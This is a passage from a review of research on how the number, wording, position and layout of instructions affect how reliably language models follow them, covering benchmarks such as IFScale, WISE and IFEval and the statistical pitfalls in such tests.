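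Liu repeated the masking and disputes what it means. In Liu's main task, a text contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to give the code at the end. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, stayed at least 96% accurate when the sentence was surrounded by up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Masking the same filler lowered its accuracy by 46 percentage points at the longest length. Masking leaves a long gap in the model's numbering of positions, which never occurs in training, and Liu thinks the gap causes the drop. That seems right for this task, but some kinds of added length do lower accuracy. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, whereas the same amount of whitespace lowered it to 36.0%.

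The number of items a model has to process seems to affect its performance more than the length of the text. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) found this in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They gave 16 models batches of easy items, such as film reviews to sort and count, using only items that every model had handled correctly one at a time. Performance fell slightly up to about 100 items and collapsed beyond 1,000. However, the items were material to process, and models may treat instructions differently.

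*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a small test with actual instructions. Adding a second copy of the system prompt barely changed a 4-billion-parameter model's tool-use score, from 22.9 to 23.6. Adding two relevant instructions raised it to 36.0 and took fewer tokens than the copy. The sketch also predicts that the copy would have little effect, because copying a whole prompt doubles each instruction along with everything around it, so every instruction keeps its share of attention. The result is therefore not evidence against dilution.

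### Rival instructions

The *instruction load* is the number of instructions a model must satisfy at once. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* with a benchmark called IFScale, which asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Some models were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more before they declined, some got steadily worse, and some fell steeply and levelled off at between 7% and 15%. At high loads, the models mostly left words out instead of using a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability".

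Newer models do much better on this test. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated it in 2026. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, Arize reports that three of the original models gave similar curves to before, but newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

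GPT-5.5 does much worse with harder requirements. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) combined up to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked each with a program. GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 models, but with seven constraints it satisfied all of them less than half the time. The number of instructions alone can't explain this, because the same model can include 5,000 words.

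Across the 15 models, the average pass rate for a single constraint out of $k$ was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each added constraint cut the rate to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints a model passed any given one 41% of the time, and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent of each other: failing one constraint said little about whether the response would fail another. But the decline was uneven. Rules that a model has to keep track of throughout a response, such as limits on the length of every word, suffered more than simple ones such as including a given word. That points to the difficulty of carrying out several rules together, which would be a problem even for a model that attended to all of them.

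*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) explains why most tests of load have this flaw. The rules all apply to the same text, so adding one makes the others harder to satisfy. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, two models kept lines of code to 79 characters in 97% and 99% of cases when that was the only rule, but in 2% and 20% when there were five other style rules. Nobody can tell from those numbers how much of the fall comes from a limit in the model and how much from the harder task.

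Kutomanov's own test avoids the problem. A model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which says to replace one word with another. No replacement makes another harder, and a program can check the word at every place. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, or up to 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. Load therefore has an effect of its own, at least in that model. The test is the cleanest evidence here for something like dilution, although Kutomanov did not look at attention.

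In realistic prompts, rules often do interfere with each other. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on MOSAIC, a benchmark that asks for short business texts, such as marketing emails, with up to 20 constraints. Compliance dropped clearly in nearly all the models once there were more than 15 constraints. Between 7 and 15, it fluctuated, apparently depending on which ones were combined. For example, requiring certain keywords made most models less likely to meet a readability target. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also found that tension between instructions accounts for an important part of the decline in compliance as their number grows.

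A conflict between instructions can look like dilution. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a 10-line prompt that told the model to set out the situation and the task before deciding, it was right every time. With the same instruction inside a product's prompt of more than 60 lines, it was right in 0% or 30% of trials, depending on the user profile in the prompt. Jo calls this "instruction dilution". But the long prompt also told the model to "Lead with specifics", and in one trial it answered "Walk" and then worked out correctly why the car needed to be there. Jo explains that the added instructions made the model answer before it had reasoned. A 60-line prompt without those instructions might not have lowered accuracy.

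Liu's experiment shows that a rival may have to concern the same thing to have much effect. When the text contained a second sentence with a different code for the same river, the models' loss, which measures how much less probable the correct answer had become, was 9 to 110 times as large. Sentences in the same format about other things made very little difference. If instructions behave similarly, a rule about citing sources would hardly compete with the museum's word limit, whereas "Give complete answers" would. The sketch's ten equally strong rivals would then be close to a worst case.

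### Position

Position effects vary from model to model. In IFScale, models were more likely to miss words near the end of the list, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words, but errors were spread more evenly across the longest lists. In MOSAIC, the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while the Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models followed later ones more reliably. However, MOSAIC's measure is biased. Only prompts with at least 18 constraints can have an 18th, so scores for late positions come entirely from prompts with many constraints, while scores for early positions also include prompts with few. Some of the apparent advantage of early constraints may therefore come from the number of constraints in the prompt. The preference for later constraints is harder to explain this way, because the bias works against it.

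Vasileva put the constraints in random order and found almost no relation between position and success, though a list of at most 12 constraints was probably too short to show much of one. Distance may matter more in a conversation. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which users added requirements over as many as 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models had trouble finding them.

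Position can matter even within a sentence. Zhan and colleagues found that moving the target number later in an instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 percentage points, while using a longer wording lowered it by 6.7. The sketch predicts neither figure, since it has no term for position and a few extra words should lower compliance very little.

### A test with context files

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) provides the best evidence that length and position may not matter. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code load a *context file* of standing instructions at the start of a session, and developers often worry that these files get too long. McMillan's file told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". The agent never wrote this comment without the file, so compliance could only come from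 the instruction.

McMillan first kept the instruction at the top of the file and varied the file's length, then moved the instruction to different positions in a 250-line file. Each condition had 50 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Length of file | Compliance | Line of the instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% | 2 | 67.7% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% | 63 | 63.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% | 128 | 64.0% |
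| 500 lines | 64.0% | 187 | 64.0% |
| | | 250 | 61.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the shortest file did worst, but this does not show that there is no effect. A study's *power* is the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect existed. For a difference of 10 percentage points, McMillan's design had a power of 99% for position but only 70% for length, so it would miss a real length effect of that size three times in ten. A separate Bayesian analysis partly compensates, as it favoured no effect of length by about ten to one. There is no such support for the absence of a position effect. McMillan can rule out position effects above about six points, but the observed gap between the top and the bottom of the file was 5.9.

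The files may also have been too short to test dilution. A coding session contains the agent's other instructions, the code it has read and the code it has written. If that comes to 30,000 tokens and the longest file adds 5,000, a 10-token instruction in the sketch would fall from 0.67% of the attention to 0.57%, which is a small change. McMillan notes that some projects have files of 5,000 lines, far longer than any in the study.

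The result for rival instructions is more surprising. McMillan added a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, and compliance was 64.1% with the file and 63.7% without it. The Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about nineteen to one. A single contradiction greatly hurt performance in Liu's experiment, but Liu's models were far smaller and had no way to tell which code was right. Claude may have treated the specific rule about one comment as overriding the general rule about tidy code.

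The largest effect in the study developed during sessions. The odds that the agent would include the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. This is consistent with the agent's own output gradually diluting the instruction. But in one task, compliance in files for interface components fell from 98% early in the session to 66% and then 14%, while it stayed high in files for pages and layouts. A general loss of attention should have affected both. McMillan noticed the trend during the analysis, without having planned to test for it, and leaves its cause open. The study also used one wording throughout, so it provides evidence about the effect of what surrounds an instruction, but not about the effect of the instruction's own form.

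### Whether attention is the cause

Many of the studies cited as evidence of dilution did not measure attention. Jaroslawicz and colleagues write of "attention degradation" on the basis of error rates alone, and Jo infers dilution from wrong answers. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@SKILLS*, argue that an agent's "attention budget" has room for fewer than a hundred reliably triggered skills (packages of instructions for particular jobs), but they rely largely on other studies of compliance. Dilution would reduce compliance, but so would conflicts between rules or a harder task.

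Liu measured attention in 126,473 trials with five models. The share of attention that went to the sentence the model needed accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while text length accounted for 2% to 8%. Among texts with no rival sentence, however, attention accounted for only 2% to 10%. The task was to find a fact, and the largest model in this part of the study had 3 billion parameters. Liu also observed attention without changing it, so low attention could be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

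An attention head can give a token a large weight and pass on information that later parts of the model ignore. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a related failure in one model that was told not to use a particular word. It compared 624 failures with 1,876 successes. The balance of attention between the forbidden word and the negation did not differ between the two groups, so a model can break a rule without having overlooked it. In the failures, the parts of the late layers that work on each token separately pushed more strongly towards the forbidden word, and the attention heads there pushed against it less.

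Other evidence fits the account better. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) looked at cases in which reasoning before the answer made models worse at following constraints, and found that the models generally paid less attention to the constraints while writing the answer, though this too is a correlation.

Longer instructions tend to receive more attention in total because they have more tokens, which complicates tests of long wording. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses a score that corrects for this. It takes the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of a head's attention, and divides the constraint's share of that set by its share of the whole text. A rule that makes up 1% of the text and 5% of the set scores 5. A long-winded rule could receive more total attention than a short one and still score lower, so a test of verbosity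 should report both figures.

The most direct test of whether attention matters is to change it. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses methods that raise the attention on an instruction while the model is running. Its own method adds a constant to the instruction's attention scores. In the sketch, adding 1 would raise the instruction's share of attention from 17% to 35%. Such methods make models follow instructions better, so more attention can cause more compliance.

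That does not establish that capitals or extra words work in the same way. Even if they do, we would still need to explain why the model attends to capitals. It may have learned to do so because writers capitalise what they care about. Attention would then be the means by which the model acts on an implicature, and the two accounts would describe the same process at different levels.

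## Testing wording and length while the requirement stays the same

To test whether wording alone changes what a model does, a researcher gives it instructions that state the same requirement in different words and keeps everything else the same. The museum could take 100 visitors' questions, put each to its assistant several times with the plain rule and several times with the long-winded one, and count the replies of under 100 words. It would have to use the same model, settings and word counter throughout. It would need to repeat each question because a model chooses its words partly at random and may meet the limit on only some attempts.

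Both wordings also need to be tested on the same questions. In McMillan's study of context files, compliance differed by 26.2 percentage points between two coding tasks, far more than any change to the file produced. If the museum tested the plain rule on questions about opening hours and the long-winded rule on questions about step-free routes, any difference in compliance would mostly reflect the questions rather than the wording.

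### Checking responses with a program

Such experiments need thousands of judgments about whether a response followed its instructions. Human judges are slow and expensive, and a model acting as judge may be wrong. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by testing only instructions that a simple program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts.

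Even simple checks can give the wrong result. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a program that looks for the exact characters will fail the response because of the added asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a looser score. The program also tries the response with its bold and italic marks, first line and last line removed, in every combination, and accepts it if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's score to 79.3%. However, the looser check may wrongly pass a reply that is over a word limit, because dropping a line can bring it under the limit.

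The IFEval paper also raises the concern that a model might be good at following one phrasing of an instruction but not others, so the prompts were reworded by a model and then edited by hand. This made the benchmark more varied, but each prompt still appears in only one wording, so IFEval can't show whether a different wording would have changed the result.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, gave every IFEval prompt nine variants, which they call cousin prompts. Three reword the prompt but keep its requirements the same, three add a further requirement that doesn't conflict with the original, and three change the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Their measure, reliable@k, counts a prompt as passed only if the model passes all $k$ versions of it. GPT-5 passed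 95.9% of the original prompts. It passed both the original and all three rewordings for 90.4% of prompts, and all ten versions for 78.4%.

Such a drop would appear even if wording had no effect, because a model that has to pass four times has four chances to fail. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would have passed all four 84.6% of the time and all ten 65.8% of the time. It did better than that, probably because its failures were concentrated on prompts that are hard in any wording. Comparing four wordings with four runs of the same wording would isolate the effect of wording. Dong and colleagues conclude that most models handle rewording well, and they find more trouble with the other two kinds of cousin prompt.

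### One requirement in ten wordings

Zhan and colleagues built their test suite, WISE, to isolate the effect of wording. Each of its 100 short requests, such as to name the largest planet in the solar system, requires an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models from seven companies answered each request three times under each wording. A program counted the words by splitting the whole response at the spaces. The main results cover eleven of the models, because two Gemini models gave very short answers whatever the target was.

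| Instruction | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% |
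| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

Six of these wordings come from a first round of tests and four from a second. The second round also repeated the baseline, "Answer using exactly N words", which scored 49.2%, nearly the same as in the first round.

WISE summarises compliance across a set of wordings with three numbers. Mean compliance is the average of the rates for each wording, worst-form compliance is the lowest rate, and the wording gap is the highest rate minus the lowest. In the first round, the mean was 42.5%, the worst was 28.9% and the gap was 21.2 percentage points. All three numbers depend on which wordings a researcher tries. Adding a wording can widen the gap but never narrow it, so the gap means little without the list of wordings tested.

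Negative wording doesn't explain the results, because the double negative "Do not fail to answer" did as well as the plain sentence. Only the three best of the ten sentences contain the phrase "exactly N words", which may be the most familiar way to ask for a word count.

The kind of error also changed. With the plain sentence, answers missed the target by 0.7 words on average, which looks like miscounting. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", they missed by almost three. "Use no word count except N" produced answers of one or two words 9.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the plain sentence. In one case DeepSeek Chat, which had met a five-word target with "Jupiter is the largest planet.", wrote only "Jupiter". Errors this large suggest that the model sometimes failed to treat N as a target.

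People rarely had this difficulty. The five annotators who agreed about "no length other than N words" also judged four other avoidance and exclusion sentences, each with four different values of N. They read each sentence as requiring exactly N words in at least 18 of 20 judgments, including "Use no word count except N", which lowered the models' compliance by 30.5 points.

### A longer sentence, and a number at the end

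To test length, Zhan and colleagues gave nine of the models two longer sentences with no negative wording, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". For comparison, they reran the plain sentence and "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Average compliance was 54.9% with the plain sentence, 48.2% with the first longer sentence, 36.7% with the second, which puts the number last, and 33.8% with the "avoid" sentence. The table gives each model's score with the plain sentence and the percentage-point change with each of the others.

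| Model | Plain | Longer | Number last | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | −16 | −45 | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.3% | +4 | +1 | −15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.3% | −1 | −13 | −31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3% | −3 | −2 | −16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.0% | −10 | −27 | −34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.7% | −1 | −6 | −14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | −15 | −28 | −44 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 49.3% | −15 | −33 | −23 |
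| Mistral Small | 26.3% | −4 | −11 | −15 |

The averages describe few of the models well. Four models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4o mini) account for nearly all of the 6.7-point drop for the longer sentence, which made no clear difference for the other five. Each percentage for a single model is based on 300 answers, so a difference of less than about eight points could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the nine with the plain sentence and kept its score with the "avoid" sentence, but its score fell by more than half when the number came last.

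The plain sentence has 5 words, the longer one has 11, and the one with the number last has 12. The two long sentences are almost equal in length, yet their averages differ by 11.5 points. Most of the harm from the 12-word sentence must therefore come from its word order, perhaps because it separates the number from "words".

Even the smaller drop isn't purely an effect of length, because the longer sentence also moves the number from the fourth word to the tenth and replaces the order "Answer" with "should", which some readers would take as less binding. The annotators didn't judge either of the long sentences, so we don't know whether people consider them equivalent to the plain one.

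### Other requirements, and the ranking of models

Requiring a particular keyword exactly once gave a similar result in six models. They complied 77.4% of the time when the instruction was positive, 55.3% when it was a direct prohibition and 44.3% when it told them to avoid doing otherwise. Most of the extra failures omitted the keyword, as if "avoid" had applied to the word itself. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done very badly with "avoid" in the word-count test, barely changed. The differences were smaller when the requirement was any length from 8 to 12 words, with compliance at 89.4% for the positive wording and 80.6% for "avoid".

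In a test with JSON, a data format, the "avoid" wording had the highest compliance, at 20.6%, compared with 13.1% for the positive wording. Zhan and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction of a wording effect depends on the requirement. But almost all of the gain came from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%. Without it, the average for the other five models would have been 14.3% for the positive wording and 13.7% for "avoid".

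Wording can also change which model looks best. With "Answer using exactly N words", Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of the eleven models. With "Use no word count except N", it came fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, and 24.1% of the pairs of models swapped order. That is well above the 9.1% (5 of 55 pairs) that swapped between the two rounds that both used the plain sentence. With "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words", 7.4% swapped, which is within the variation seen when the wording stays the same.

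### One rule in coding agents' context files

Most of the work that people give to models is very different from answering a trivia question in eight words. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested wording in ordinary programming work in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* They took 86 tasks from 10 software projects that already had context files, and added one rule as the last line of each file. As in McMillan's study, the rule required a marker comment that a program could find. The agent had to put "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function it added or changed.

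They wrote the rule in four styles. The direct version just gives the order. The explanatory version adds that the company's audit system uses the comment to find functions that agents have touched. The conditional version begins "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibitive version begins "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". Each agent attempted every task three times with each version. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent touched had the comment.

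| Model and the software that ran it | Direct | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

For Claude Opus 5, only the conditional version differed significantly from any other, scoring lower than the direct and explanatory versions. Claude Sonnet 5, the less capable of the two Claude models, was far more sensitive to the wording, and all the differences between its four scores were significant. Adding the reason lowered Sonnet 5's score by 22 points but tripled gpt-oss-120b's compliance.

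The direct, conditional and prohibitive versions are all 20 or 21 words long, so length can't explain the differences between them. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether the condition applies. However, the direct version also covers only functions the agent adds or changes, so it requires the same judgement, and the conditional version differs only in stating the condition first.

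"Never" sounds at least as strict as a direct order, so a model that treated form as a sign of a rule's importance should have followed the prohibitive version at least as closely as the direct one. Sonnet 5 followed it about a quarter as often. If the two versions ask for the same thing, this counts against a simple version of the implicature account for this model.

### How such tests can mislead

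Four sentences in WISE begin with "Avoid" and ask for exactly N words, and their scores ranged from 25.2% to 46.9%. A researcher who tested only one of them could have concluded that "avoid" was harmless or advised everybody against it, depending on which one they chose. Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own study, which uses a single sentence for each style. The results of such a test can't reveal the problem. Researchers need several sentences for each style to check whether scores differ more between styles than within them.

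*Unnoticed changes of scope.* The direct rule in the context files refers to "every Python function", whereas the conditional one refers to "a Python function". An agent that changed six functions and marked only one has arguably done what the conditional version requires, but it fails the test. If this happened often, many sessions would have only some of the changed functions marked, and scoring each function separately would show this.

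The prohibitive version is ambiguous in another way, because "modify a Python function without the comment" can also mean modifying a function that doesn't have the comment yet. An agent that read it this way would leave existing functions alone. There is little sign that this happened. Tsuchida and colleagues excluded sessions in which agents touched no functions, and these made up 74 of 1,032 sessions for the prohibitive version and 72 for the direct one.

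Tests of length are especially prone to this fault because it is hard to lengthen a prompt without adding content. Baxi (2025), *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, kept a 35-word limit fixed while varying the prompt from about 135 words to about 2, and reports that models broke the limit most often when the prompt was around 27 words. But the shorter prompts also had less context and fewer examples, and a two-word prompt can't state the limit. The paper's scores for the 27-word prompts are also inconsistent with each other, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of length.

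*Ceilings and floors.* If a model almost always or almost never complies, its compliance rate reveals little about the effect of wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the 8-to-12-word range in 100%, 100% and 98.7% of answers under the three wordings, but its exact word counts varied a good deal with wording. Similarly, Qwen3-Coder-Next's scores of 0% to 1.3% don't show that style has no effect on it. When scores stay close to 0% or 100% under every wording, the remedy is an easier or harder requirement, respectively. Near 0%, a large relative difference can also look small in percentage points. Gpt-oss-120b followed the direct rule about 17 times as often as the prohibitive one, but the gap was only 6.3 points.

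*All-or-nothing scoring* can have the opposite effect and make small differences look large. Suppose an agent marks each function 95% of the time with one wording and 90% with another, independently of the other functions. In sessions with five functions, it will mark all five 77% of the time with the first wording and 59% with the second, so a five-point difference becomes an 18-point difference. Compliance rates for whole sessions therefore can't be compared directly with McMillan's, which are for single functions.

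*Scoring that rejects valid answers.* Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that many reports of sensitivity to wording come from faulty scoring. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The usual scoring method takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it write a reply. When Hua and colleagues let the model reply and had another model judge whether the reply was correct, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

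A strict program did as well as the judge on mathematics problems, where it could recognise different ways of writing the same answer. The trouble therefore lies in crude scoring rules, not in programs as such. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. When people marked a sample of the replies, they reached the same verdict for all twelve templates on only 73% of the questions.

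These findings don't apply directly to instructions about form. A judge that ignores formatting is suitable for deciding whether a science answer is right, but it would miss whether a response kept to a word limit or returned bare JSON. It is better to read a sample of failures under each wording. In WISE's JSON test, some models wrapped a correct object in code-block marks, and the verifier failed them. That is a real failure only if the program receiving the response can't remove the marks. If one wording makes a model add them more often, the model will appear to follow that wording less well.

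To audit the automatic checker for *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, a person judged 100 responses without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker had failed 47 of them, eight by mistake (about one in six), and had wrongly passed none. Errors like these lower every score, but they distort a comparison only if they are more common with one wording than with another. The prompts need checking too, and Dong and colleagues had to correct some in IFEval that were flawed or ambiguous.

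With too few repeats, luck can look like an effect of wording. Suppose all four of the museum's versions have a true compliance rate of 90%, and the museum tests each on 25 replies. By luck alone, the best and worst versions will differ by about 12 points on average. With 400 replies for each version, the average difference would be about 3 points. A researcher can find out how much of a gap is luck by running one wording twice, as Zhan and colleagues did.

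Repeating a task gives a researcher less information than adding a new one, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Tsuchida and colleagues therefore averaged the three attempts at each task before comparing styles. But their 86 tasks come from only 10 projects, and tasks from one project share code and a context file, so they warn that their results may look more statistically certain than they are. McMillan estimated, from simulations based on the study's own data, that 50 sessions per condition gave at least a 98% chance of detecting a change of 15 points.

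Scores also depend on when they are collected. DeepSeek Chat followed "Answer using exactly N words" 36.3% of the time in WISE's first round and 34.0% in the second, but 49.3% in the test of longer sentences. This may be because its provider can change the model behind that name, so only scores collected together are safe to compare.

### What the results say about verbosity

Of these tests, the longer sentence in WISE tests verbosity most directly. It adds six words that carry almost no information, and about half the models became less likely to comply. In the context files, 11 extra words made no difference to Claude Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's compliance and raised that of gpt-oss-120b, but those words also gave a reason for the rule. These tests provide no good evidence that models in general follow a longer instruction less strictly. The arrangement of a sentence can matter more than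 its length, and wording that works for one model may fail with another.

The museum's long-winded rule is 20 words longer than its plain one, which is well beyond what WISE tested. WISE also put the requirement in the same message as the question, whereas the museum's rule would be in a system prompt. Finally, WISE ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off. Dong and colleagues found that longer reasoning usually made a model more consistent across cousin prompts, so a reasoning model may be less sensitive to wording than WISE suggests.

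These experiments measure only compliance rates, so they can't show whether a wordy rule makes a model more likely to break the limit for a visitor with an allergy, or to apply it to a letter. The implicature account makes its most distinctive predictions about such cases, because a reader who thinks a wordy manager is hedging might still keep to the limit in ordinary replies.

To separate the effect of length from that of arrangement, a test would need both short and long sentences, with the number near the beginning in some of each and near the end in others. Each of the four groups would need several sentences, and people would have to confirm that all the sentences were equally binding. If the long sentences did worse wherever the number appeared, length would be a plausible cause. If they did worse only when the number came late, the museum could use a long sentence as long as it put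 "100 words" near the beginning.

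## Testing numbering, headings and layout

Layout is easier to test than wording. Rewording a rule always risks changing what it requires, but the line breaks, symbols and numbers around the words can change while the words stay the same. The museum could put the same rules in a paragraph, on separate lines, in a bulleted list or in a table.

### Early results on formatting

The best-known finding is that small changes in formatting can greatly change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave models 53 tasks, such as sorting passages into types of stereotype. They varied only the spacing, the capitalisation of labels such as "Answer", the separators after them and the style of any numbering. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between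 formats. In one task with a smaller version of the model, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing among the task's four possible answers would have scored about 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong answers rather than just making the task harder.

GPT-3.5's scores varied less with format. Across 320 formats, the gap between its best and worst scores was 6.4 points on the median task, but 56 points on one task. A format that worked well for one model often didn't for another.

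*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He et al., 2024) compared plain text, markdown (which marks headings with "#" and bold text with asterisks), and the data formats JSON and YAML. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), the format significantly affected the GPT models' performance, but no format was best in every case, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5.

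Both studies measured how well models performed tasks, so they don't show whether layout makes a model follow a rule more strictly. The scoring method may also explain part of the largest effects. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer the model gave the highest probability, and Hua and colleagues later found that this kind of scoring exaggerates sensitivity in newer models. Later work better supports the finding that different formats suit different models. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025) reports that markdown worked significantly better than other formats for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral, and significantly worse for GPT-4o mini and Phi-3.

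### Up to 160 rules in four layouts

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested layout with rules that a program could check. Five models wrote short essays while following 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules at once. Every set included the same five rules: a word-count range, a required first word, a required closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. Eliav presented the rules as markdown, plain text, flowing prose or a table, and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each model wrote 20 essays for each of the 48 combinations of rule count, format and placement.

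The first table gives the share of essays that satisfied every rule, averaged over all layouts and both placements.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

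With 120 or 160 rules, no model wrote a perfect essay. Eliav emphasises that this happened in every layout, but we can't learn much about layout from a score of zero. A model that kept each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, would keep them all in only 1.7% of its essays. A layout that raised or lowered the 95% slightly would make no visible difference to the number of perfect essays.

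The models also got worse at following individual rules. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, about 77% of its essays would have been perfect, but only 23.8% were. This could have the same causes as in any test where all the rules apply to the same text. For example, some rules may make others harder to follow.

The share of individual rules a model kept is a better measure of the effect of layout. The second table shows how many percentage points higher that share was with markdown than with plain text.

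| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.5 | −1.1 | −0.7 | +5.1 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| Qwen 35B | +0.3 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.8 |
| Qwen 27B | +2.3 | −0.5 | +1.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Each figure compares 40 essays with 40 others, and one bad essay can break many rules at once, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. Only Qwen 35B shows a steady trend, and it did better without markdown. Gemini's gain from markdown at 80 rules is slightly larger than any of Qwen 35B's losses, but it disappears at 120 rules.

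Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message often mattered more. With 160 rules, the move raised compliance by 6.6 points in Haiku and 5.1 in Qwen 35B, and lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini and 1.8 in Qwen 27B. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. The Qwen 27B result may be due to chance, because the statistical test treats all the checks as independent, even though each essay contributes 160 of them. The larger differences are less likely to be, but they aren't purely effects of layout, because the move also changes whether the rules seem to come from the developer or the user.

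### A failure that looked like an effect of prose

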